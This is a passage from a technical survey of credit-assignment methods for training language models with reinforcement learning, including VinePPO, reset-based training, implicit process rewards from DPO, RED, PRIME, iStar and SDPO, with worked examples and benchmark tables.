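| "40 is an even number" | Yes | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | No |
| "25% of 40 is 15", which the next step corrects | No | 0.5 → 0.2 | −0.3 | No |
| "That's wrong, 25% of 40 is 10" | Yes | 0.2 → 0.7 | +0.5 | Yes, if the error stays in |
| "The coupon is already counted", after a price of $25 | No | 0.4 → 1 | +0.6 | Yes, because subtracting the coupon would give $20 |

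The remark about even numbers is true but useless. The error and its correction together earn +0.2, the same as writing the correct line in the first place, so a model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to fix it. If developers rewarded rises in value and ignored falls, the error and its correction would earn +0.5, and training would encourage the model to make mistakes in order to fix them.

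### Accurate credit for a lucky answer

The false claim about the coupon comes from response B, whose two errors cancel. A is correct throughout, and C goes wrong only in its last step. Their step values might look like this:

| Response | Value after each step | Progress of each step | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 1 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4, 1 | −0.3, +0.2, +0.6 | +0.5 |
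| C | 0.7, 0.8, 0 | +0.2, +0.1, −0.8 | −0.5 |

GRPO gave all three of C's steps an advantage of −1. Progress gives C's two good steps the same credit as A's and puts all the blame on the third.

Progress also penalizes B's first false line, because most continuations from it end in a wrong answer. GRPO gave that line +1. A model that stops making the first error no longer benefits from the second, so accurate credit indirectly discourages B's reasoning. But B's false claim about the coupon earns +0.6, the largest bonus in the table, because it stops the model from subtracting another $5 and so raises the chance of answering $25. That increase is real, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't remove the bonus.

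A and B also have the same total, because rewarding progress is potential-based shaping with step value as the potential. This shaping improves how the score is divided among the steps but adds no information about whether the reasoning is sound.

### Estimating value by resampling

Developers can't observe step values directly, but they can estimate them. The state of a text generator is just the text so far, so they can return to any point in a response and let the model continue from there. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on this idea:

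1. Cut the response after a step.
2. Have the current model write K continuations from the cut.
3. Check their final answers and average the scores to estimate the step's value.
4. Do the same at the previous cut and subtract to get the step's progress.

If 7 of 9 continuations from the end of C's second step reach $25, that step's estimated value is 0.78. C's third step ends the response with a wrong answer, so its value is exactly 0 and its progress is −0.78. VinePPO uses each step's progress as the advantage for every token in that step and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

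In an example from the paper, the model has to find a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. It starts with a 40% chance of success. Announcing that it will expand the product leaves the chance at 40%, and the expansion itself raises it to 100%. The three remaining steps are correct, but each makes zero progress because the chance is already 100%. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps on a sample of MATH problems had little or no effect on the chance of success.

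The estimates are noisy. If the true value is v, the standard error of an average over K continuations is:

standard error = √( v(1 − v)/K )

With K = 9 and v = 0.5, the standard error of one estimate is about 0.17. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the +0.2 that A's first step deserves. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each cut. However, an estimate that is too high adds exactly as much credit to the step before the cut as it removes from the step after. The training update is correct on average even with K = 1, so noise slows learning but doesn't bias it.

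Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the value before every step of a 20-step response with K = 9 takes 180 continuations, or about as much text as 95 full responses. The compute needed grows quickly as reasoning gets longer. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used 100 GPU-hours to estimate values for 30 AIME problems, with at most 40 segments per response. It also found that limiting the length of continuations cuts off many that would have reached the right answer, which makes the estimated values too low.

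### What resampling revealed about PPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the predictions of PPO's value network for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, using the average of 256 continuations as the true value. The network's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.03 for VinePPO's estimates. The network was also less accurate later in a solution, where the text is less like what it was trained on, while resampling became more accurate.

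The network was especially poor at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the 20% rate of random guessing for most of training. It still seemed well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in scores. A network could achieve that largely by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution.

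PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them isolates the effect of better credit. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers:

| Method | MATH, RhoMath 1.1B | MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K, RhoMath 1.1B | GSM8K, DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.8 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 |
| PPO | 18.1 | 42.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| VinePPO | 23.0 | 46.0 | 53.4 | 80.1 |

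The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose with the number of continuations, K, from 19.9% with K = 1 to 21.2% with K = 3 and 23.0% with K = 9. VinePPO's training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, and it reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 3 times as fast with the smaller model and 1.5 times as fast with the larger one.

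These models date from 2024 and wrote much shorter solutions than current reasoning models, so the time savings may not carry over. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

### Rewarding value instead of progress

Wu, Han and colleagues (*ProcessThinker*, 2026) used the same kind of sampling but rewarded each response by the average value of its steps. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can answer questions about videos, sampling four continuations per step and scoring at most six steps per response. With four responses per prompt, each prompt takes up to 96 continuations.

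Average value ranks the shirt responses differently than total progress does. A averages 0.83, B 0.53 and C 0.5. A now scores higher than B, because B spent most of its length at points from which the model usually fails. But C scores almost as well as B even though only B's answer is right. An unusual but sound method could also score poorly if its value stayed low until the final steps. Average value also rewards an early safe position more than once, the flaw that Jia and colleagues found in summing Q-values.

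In Wu and colleagues' tests on four video benchmarks, the untrained model's average accuracy was 56.3%. Training raised it to 57.6% when they rewarded final answers, 59.7% when they rewarded only average value and 57.9% when they combined the two rewards. Rewarding average value favours responses that look promising early, so it changes what the model is trained to do as well as how credit is divided. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes produced the gain.

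### Segments and trees

Resampling from fewer points in a response takes less compute. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) divides a response into segments longer than a token and estimates one advantage for each. The simplest version applies that advantage to every token in the segment. An improved version applies it only to tokens the model had given a low probability, on the theory that these are where the response could easily have gone another way. This can concentrate training on the decisive tokens, but if the model gives high probability to an error such as "25% of 40 is 15", the error may receive no update.

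Sampling responses as a tree lets each continuation contribute to more than one value estimate. Suppose the model writes three versions of the first segment, continues each in three ways, and then finishes each of those in three ways, producing 27 complete responses. The value at the prompt is the average of all 27 scores, the value after each first segment is the average of 9, and the value after each second segment is the average of 3. Later estimates use fewer scores, but no continuation is used only for measurement. Zhang describes TEMPO, a method that branches at points where the model could have taken different paths and passes the results back up the tree.

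### Returning to the first error

The methods above measure many steps in a response. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead choose one point in a failed response, return to it and train on what the model writes next. They call this a *reset*.

For each prompt, the model writes four ordinary responses and four new endings that continue a failed response from the same point. GRPO compares the four endings, and this comparison doesn't update the shared opening. If the model restarts response C from the end of its second step, some endings will subtract the coupon and others will add it. GRPO then assigns the difference in their scores to the words that caused it.

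Samanta and colleagues compared two ways to choose the reset point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to find the first wrong step in its own failed response and resets to just before it.

The theory shows why it matters where a method resets. Let p be the share of the points a model passes through where a different next step would substantially improve its chances. Resetting only to these points reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of 1/p, ignoring constants. If p is 0.1, the method needs about a hundredth of the samples and guarantees about ten times the improvement. The result assumes a perfect way of recognizing such points, doesn't count the work needed to find them, and covers only a single update.

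The researchers trained two models on 400 Olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and six with OLMo-3-7B, while RRPO was roughly comparable to GRPO overall. The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on four of the ten:

| Method | Olympiad problems | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 71.4% | 65.8% | 26.6% |
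| GRPO | 25.0% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 26.9% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, tree version | 25.1% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 24.5% |
| RRPO | 25.7% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 39.8% |
| SRPO | 25.5% | 74.9% | 80.6% | 45.5% |

None of the methods improved accuracy on the kind of problem used for training. SRPO's gains came in other subjects, and some varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points in physics. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that better credit assignment taught the model to solve Olympiad problems.

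A coding experiment gives clearer support. SRPO learned two to three times as fast as GRPO and RRPO on 383 programming problems, judged by held-out tests. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 find the first error in each failed response. About half of SRPO's resets were at or before that error. From those resets, at least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the error remained in the text. Some of this gap could reflect easier problems, since the researchers didn't assign the reset points at random.

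Resets begin only from wrong answers, so they never revisit response B. Samanta and colleagues treat a point as improvable if the reasoning contains an error, because error-free reasoning leads to the right answer. But reasoning with errors can also lead to the right answer.

### When the model proposes a better step

Resampling gives no credit to any step if every continuation fails. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied problems this hard. Its method, intervention training, shows a model its own failed response and a reference solution. The model finds its first error and writes a single step to replace it.

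They tested these corrections on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, the model wrote 32 continuations from several starting points:

| Starting point | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| After the first error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the first error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
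| After a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the error made almost no difference, because the model rarely found a better step by itself. At a success rate of 0.07%, only about one in 1,400 continuations would be correct, so an estimate from nine continuations would almost always be zero. A correction based on the reference solution raised the success rate about 22-fold. Much of InT's benefit therefore comes from information in the reference solution rather than from locating the error.

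Yang and colleagues next trained the model to imitate the correct opening of each failed response followed by the correction. They left out the rest of the solution, because including it nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve. The corrections were usually under 200 tokens long, while full responses averaged nearly 7,000, so the model was mostly imitating its own writing. They then ran ordinary GRPO.

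The original model scored 11.7% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level questions. GRPO alone raised this to 23.5%, and the final model scored 25.6%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report average scores of 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO alone, but these averages include performance on the training problems. Across only the four test sets, the averages are 34.9 for InT and 32.0 for GRPO.

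### Cheaper substitutes for resampling

RREDCoT avoids writing any continuations. After each segment, it measures the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer and to a reference solution. A segment earns credit for raising these probabilities:

credit ∝ change in P(reference answer) + change in P(reference solution)

Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text, and RREDCoT's training runs needed only 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as runs without it. But the reference is only one of many possible solutions. A model that switches to a different valid method may assign the reference solution a lower probability, so a good step can lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be meaningless for problems with several very different solutions, though they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

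With Qwen3-4B, RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of five benchmarks. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 to GRPO's 85.0%, but 58.3% on AIME 2025 to GRPO's 60.0%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain. The credit RREDCoT assigned correlated fairly well with resampled values, especially late in a response.

The reference solution adds some information about the reasoning. B's false lines might make a sound derivation less likely to follow, which would lower their credit. But this rewards steps for resembling one solution rather than for being sound, and B's last step would still gain credit for making the reference answer of 25 more probable.

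*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each token affects the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The more accurate version of the method hides one token at a time and records how much the model's probabilities for its answer change. The version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to the model's representation of every token and estimates each token's effect in a single backward pass.

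The method then multiplies the response's GRPO advantage by a weight for each token. With a threshold of 0.4 on a scale of influence from 0 to 1, a token at 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25 and a token at 0.7 gets a weight of 2. Finally, the method rescales the weights to average 1. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3% on mathematics tests with GRPO, 51.1% with random weights, 53.2% with the version that uses less compute and 53.7% with the more accurate one.

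The weights are never negative, so they can't change the sign of a step's credit. C's correct calculation of the discount strongly affects its answer, so that step may receive even more of the blame than under GRPO. B's false lines may also receive more praise.

Ielanskyi and colleagues object to this whole approach, arguing that such weights are redundant. They found that influence measured by leaving out parts of a response closely tracks gradient size, and gradient descent already changes the model more where gradients are larger. However, Li and colleagues' weights did better than random ones, which suggests that the weights can still help, at least in training runs like theirs.

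Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, can assign credit to steps that matter only in combination. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. The values sum to the total score, steps that contribute equally get equal credit, and a step that never changes the score gets zero. Calculating the values exactly for n steps requires scoring 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 steps. SCAR, a method Zhang describes, therefore estimates them from a sample.

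Shapley values still depend on what replaces a missing step. If a correct step replaces each of B's errors when that error is left out, the answer is right with neither error or both, and wrong with only one. Whichever error is added first lowers the score by 1, and the second raises it by 1, so each error has a Shapley value of 0 and B isn't penalized for either.

### Removing actions and replaying the rest

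Developers can test more directly whether a step was necessary when a model acts in a simulated environment. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and for purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store. The researchers remove an action from a successful trajectory, along with any later actions that have become impossible, and replay the rest. If the task still succeeds, the action was redundant.

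An action can be unnecessary even if the task fails without it. In one example from TrajEvolve, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Removing only the return trip leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails, even though the whole detour was pointless. TrajEvolve tests actions in order and leaves out those it has already found redundant, so it removes the trip to the bathroom first, which makes the return trip redundant too.

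Value estimates don't identify such detours well. If an agent can easily return to the cabinet, going to the bathroom barely changes its chance of success, so the trip gets almost no credit or blame. TrajEvolve penalizes the trip by lowering a successful trajectory's reward in proportion to its share of redundant actions. This adds a preference for efficiency that the original reward lacked, but it doesn't assess whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

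TrajEvolve trains a small model to recognize redundant actions and also trains the agent on improved versions of its past trajectories. The table gives success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.1% | 58.3% | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2% | 71.9% | 95.3% | 82.0% |

Successful trajectories in ALFWorld also became shorter, averaging 7.9 actions instead of 11.3. But removing the improved trajectories from the method hurt performance more than removing the credit for individual steps, so better credit explains only part of the gain.

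Removing an action and replaying the rest works as a test only for actions that change the environment. Looking at an object can give the agent information it needs, but replaying the recorded actions succeeds even without the look. Wen and colleagues label all such actions necessary by default. Written reasoning has the same problem, since the line "40 − 10 = 30" can still be replayed after "25% of 40 is 10" is deleted.

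### When a comparison identifies a cause

Each of these methods compares what happened with some alternative. Zhang defines the credit for an action a as a difference between two average scores:

credit = average of [ score with a − score with an alternative a′ ], starting from the same state

The definition is incomplete until the researcher specifies how to choose the alternative, which model continues afterwards and for how long, and how to score the result. Different choices give different quantities, and researchers may call any of them credit. For example, VinePPO compares a step with what the model would usually write at that point, while TrajEvolve compares an action with leaving it out.

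Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of this quantity if both alternatives start from the same restored state and everything afterwards follows the same rules. Resampling text nearly meets these conditions, so B's +0.6 can be an accurate estimate of the false claim's causal effect on the final answer.

However, putting the same text back into a model doesn't always restore its exact state. Its stored calculations and random sampler's state may differ, which can add noise. Zhang advises repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary. An agent's environment is harder to restore, because web pages, files and other hidden conditions may have changed.

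Records of past behaviour may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a device has a hidden setting, 0 or 1, with equal probability. An agent always presses the button that matches the setting, and it always succeeds. The log contains only the button and the result. Two explanations fit it perfectly:

| Explanation | Button 1 works | Button 0 works | Average effect of pressing 1 instead of 0 |
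|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | Only in setting 0 | +0.5 |
| Second | Only in setting 1 | Always | −0.5 |

No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two explanations. A researcher would have to restore the device to a known setting and try the other button, or have good reason to believe that nothing hidden affected both the choice and the result.

Zhang therefore ranks evidence by how the comparison was made. Rerunning from a restored state gives the strongest evidence, followed by records that meet these stricter assumptions. Comparisons inside a model and learned predictions, such as those of PPO's value network, can be useful for training, but they don't establish what caused the result. Zhang recommends checking them against reruns on a shared set of cases.

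## Dividing a whole-response preference among tokens and segments

Resampling measures a step's credit by generating new text. Methods that need less compute use a trained model to turn a response's single existing score or preference into rewards for tokens or segments. They need no labels for individual steps, so their accuracy depends on what the model has learned from judgments of whole responses.

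### The token rewards inside direct preference optimization

DPO, which trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, implicitly gives every token a reward. Its starting point is the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, in which a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(response) × exp(R/β). Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before training. Solving for the score gives:

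R(response) = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to one prompt. DPO can therefore fit people's choices by adjusting the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Each log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what a single term means. Under the drift penalty, the best policy satisfies two equations:

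β log π\*(aₜ | sₜ) = Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)

Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁)

Substituting the second into the first gives:

β log [π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)

The right-hand side is an optimal advantage, the shaped reward that Knox and colleagues analyzed. The advantage is positive for tokens that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

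A three-token example shows why this is only one possible division. Asked for the capital of Australia, a reference model writes "It is Canberra" half the time and "It is Sydney" half the time. People prefer the first answer in 80% of comparisons. With β = 1, DPO raises the probability of "Canberra" to 80%. The log-ratios are 0 for "It" and "is", ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 for "Canberra" and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for "Sydney". Other token rewards fit the same preferences:

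| Division | "It" | "is" | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's log-ratios | 0 | 0 | +0.47 | −0.92 | +0.47, −0.92 |
| Some credit for the opening | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.07 | −1.32 | +0.47, −0.92 |
| A penalty for the opening | −1.00 | 0 | +1.47 | +0.08 | +0.47, −0.92 |

The totals differ by 1.39 in every row, which corresponds to an 80% preference. In the last row, even "Sydney" has a positive reward. DPO produces the first row because the model's probabilities must sum to 1 at each position, not because anyone judged the individual words.

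That division makes sense here because the two answers differ in only one word. If a rejected response contains two mistakes, a single comparison can't show which one the judge disliked. The model has to learn that from other comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the entry-level position to a management position and the $38,000 offer to $250,000. They then calculated the token rewards from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. The rewards fell on the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging but qualitative, and they call for larger studies.

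They also searched for summaries with a high total reward, which is equivalent to searching for summaries to which the trained model assigns high probability. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. Wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates, which is typical when a search exploits errors in a learned reward.

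### Spreading a reward model's score over the text

A separate reward model can supply token rewards too. It reads a response from left to right, so its output layer can produce a score after any token, although developers train it only on scores for complete responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, reward each token by the change in score when it joins the text:

rₜ = R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1)

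The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. RED is therefore another case of potential-based shaping.

In an example from the RED paper, a model is asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. It answers "Yes", then restates the claim in a full sentence, and the reward model scores the response 0.8. Ordinary training assigns the whole score to the end-of-response token, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes".

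*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instead divides the score using the reward model's *attention weights*, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token. A token with 10% of the weight gets 10% of the score. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. In the shirt problem, responses A and C begin with the same two correct steps. If A's score is positive and C's is negative, this method rewards those steps in A and penalizes them in C. RED gives them the same credit in both, because its rewards depend only on the text so far. *SCAR* (2025), which uses Shapley values, criticizes attention as only a heuristic guide to importance.

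Li and colleagues compared these methods on Nectar, a set of questions with ranked answers. With LLaMA-7B, the average score from the reward model was 1.46 after ordinary PPO, −0.43 with attention weights and 3.48 with RED. That score comes from the same reward model that guided the training, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 to compare the answers with those from before reinforcement learning:

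| Model and method | Reward model's score | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED greatly improved the oldest model by both measures. With the two newer models, RED raised the reward model's score, but wins and losses as judged by GPT-4 increased by about the same amount, so the answers were not clearly better.

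The main objection to RED is that a reward model trained on complete responses may be unreliable on fragments. Its training doesn't determine the right score for a fragment such as "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was". An error in one intermediate score raises one token's reward and lowers the next token's by the same amount, which gives RED some protection. But PPO often gives distant rewards less weight, so the errors may not cancel completely.

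Li and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding random noise to the token rewards and adjusting the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation in the rewards, RED did better than a single reward at the end, so an inaccurate division can still speed up learning. They acknowledge that their method can't accurately reward individual reasoning steps, which makes it hard to improve mathematics or coding without specialized data.

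### Training a reward model on segments

Another answer to the objection is to train the reward model to score fragments. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, use segments because many tokens are pieces of words, such as "Brit" or "cod", with little meaning of their own. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the starting model over the response and begin a new segment wherever the entropy of its next-token prediction exceeds 1.75. Tokens inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than the start of a new one.
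2. Train a reward model to score each segment. The average of the segment scores is the score of the response, and the Bradley–Terry loss fits these averages to preferences between whole responses.
3. During PPO, adjust each segment's reward for the usual mean and spread at that position in a response, then divide it equally among the segment's tokens.

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with several combinations of reward model and reward placement. AI judges scored the results on two sets of user requests. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length:

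| Reward model scores | PPO rewards | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 18.89% | 25.1% |
| Whole responses | Whole responses | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 25.56% | 32.8% |
| Tokens | Tokens | 27.82% | 27.2% |
| Segments | Segments | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| Whole responses | Segments | 14.39% | 11.1% |
| Segments | Whole responses | 27.15% | 30.9% |

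Using the whole-response reward model on segments made the language model worse than it was before training. This is the strongest evidence for the objection about fragments, though the way the rewards add up may have contributed to the decline. If each segment receives the score of the text so far instead of the change in score, PPO counts early text repeatedly. A run of negative scores would also teach the model to stop early, and average response length did fall from 1,473 characters to 691. RED avoids this problem by using the change in score as the reward.

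The segment reward model did no better than the ordinary one when it gave a single score for the whole response, so its benefit came from placing rewards within the response rather than from judging complete responses better. The adjustment for position was also essential. With simpler adjustments or none, training with segment rewards scored only 17% to 20% on AlpacaEval, well below ordinary whole-response training.

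The preferences still cover only whole responses, so the segment scores rely on patterns across many examples. A phrase that often appears in preferred responses can earn a high score even though nobody judged it separately. Averaging the segment scores is also an assumption. It suits chat responses made up of more and less useful phrases, but in a proof it could let many good lines outweigh one fatal error. Yin and colleagues say the choice of how to combine scores should depend on the task and data.

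Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, choose among the possible divisions using a different assumption. In simulated robot tasks, they train a separate model to predict what happens next and measure which earlier moments it draws on most. They assume that human judges notice the same moments, and train the reward model to give those moments a larger share of the total. The method reached a success rate of at least 80% on some tasks with as little as half the feedback. The evaluation compared the method with hand-written rewards, so it doesn't show whether human judges do notice those moments.

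### Token rewards learned from correct answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, apply log-ratios to problems with an answer checker. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model, π_φ, alongside the policy. The second model acts as a PRM (a model that scores reasoning steps), but it learns only from the checker's labels. Its score for a response is:

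v(response) = Σ β log [π_φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

PRIME repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
2. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. It trains π_φ to make σ(v) close to 1 for correct responses and close to 0 for wrong ones.
4. Each term in the sum becomes a token reward. A token's advantage combines the rewards from that token onwards with the checker's score, after subtracting baselines from the other responses.
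5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy.

Cui and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 training steps, it averaged 36.9% with the checker's scores alone and 41.0% with PRIME. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without it, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training score, so it was about twice as fast overall.

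Training π_φ on the policy's latest responses also reduces the problem of unfamiliar text. When Cui and colleagues trained a version in advance on 500,000 extra responses and then left it unchanged, it was highly accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed. A version that started from the same model as the policy and was trained during the run improved steadily and gave better results.

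A further experiment helps explain PRIME's gains. Using the log-ratios as rewards worked much better than using their running total as a baseline, the role of PPO's value function. Without discounting, the two advantages are:

as a baseline: Aₜ = checker's score − v(text before t)

as rewards: Aₜ = checker's score + v(whole response) − v(text before t)

PRIME's total reward differs from the baseline's only by v(whole response), the second model's estimate of whether the complete response is correct. PRIME therefore changes the total reward as well as dividing it, and two correct responses can receive different totals. The improvement over the baseline comes from that extra term, so it isn't evidence for better division alone.

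Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained on many outcomes can learn to predict failure after a false line, so the extra term could favour response A over B in the shirt problem. But the checker labels B as correct, and training on that label raises B's score, so any preference for A depends on what the model has learned from other responses.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of PRM, found no further improvement from adding step labels. It tested whether the scores helped select solutions with correct final answers, so the result doesn't show that the PRM recognizes unsound steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that when many imperfect rewards are added up, errors accumulate and a policy can learn to repeat steps that score higher than they should.

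### Step rewards for agents

PRIME's loss requires each response to count as correct or incorrect, while iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), requires only a ranking. iStar trains agents that act over many turns and treats the reasoning and action in each turn as a single step.

In each round, the agent makes several attempts at a task, and a checker or AI judge sorts them into better and worse ones. iStar trains a PRM on pairs of attempts with the DPO loss, using the previous version of the agent as the reference model. The reward for a step is the log-ratio between the PRM's probability for it and the previous agent's. After standardizing these rewards across the group, iStar adds them to the usual advantage:

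advantage of a step = advantage of the whole attempt + α × standardized reward of the step

PRIME adds up the rewards from a token onwards, whereas iStar uses only the current step's reward. iStar's choice fits Rafailov and colleagues' result, since a log-ratio that is already an advantage accounts for later rewards.

On WebShop's shopping tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 77.4% of the time with outcome rewards alone, 81.5% with PRIME and 86.5% with iStar, averaged over three runs. Liu and colleagues also varied parts of the method in single runs:

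| Rewards | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and tokens | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Outcome and steps, added before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Outcome and steps, with separate advantages | 89.1% | 93.0% |

VisualSokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Step rewards beat token rewards on both tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that token rewards are too noisy over long attempts. Yin and colleagues also found that a unit larger than a token worked best. How iStar combined the rewards mattered about as much as the size of the unit.

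Liu and colleagues report gains of 14% and 48% in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the relative gains are about 2% and 7%.

### A model that re-scores its own answer

The methods so far derive token rewards from a score, a label or a ranking, but many environments return more detailed feedback. For example, when a program crashes, the error message can show the line and the input that caused the failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents SDPO, a method that turns such feedback into token rewards.

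The model first answers normally. SDPO then puts the feedback into the prompt and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer. In this second role the model is called the *self-teacher*. The advantage of a token is:

Aₜ = log [ π(aₜ | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(aₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose response C has reached $30, and the model gives "+" and "−" a 50% chance each before the $5 coupon. Given a correct solution, the model instead gives "+" a 5% chance and "−" a 95% chance. The advantages are ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3 for "+" and ln(0.95/0.5) = +0.64 for "−". The earlier, correct lines keep about the same probability, so their advantages are close to 0. SDPO can reward "−" even though the model didn't write it. Like RREDCoT, SDPO scores existing text instead of generating more.

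Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed targets because otherwise, as *DemoPSD* (2026) explains, the self-teacher could drift towards the original answer and ignore the extra information. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the log-ratios have no general limit in size. A fall in probability from 50% to 0.05%, for example, gives −6.9. Hübotter and colleagues keep training stable with a bounded measure of difference and a self-teacher that changes slowly. Accuracy on a set of recent programming problems peaked at 36.1% when the self-teacher changed as fast as the model, compared with 50.6% for the best slow-changing version.

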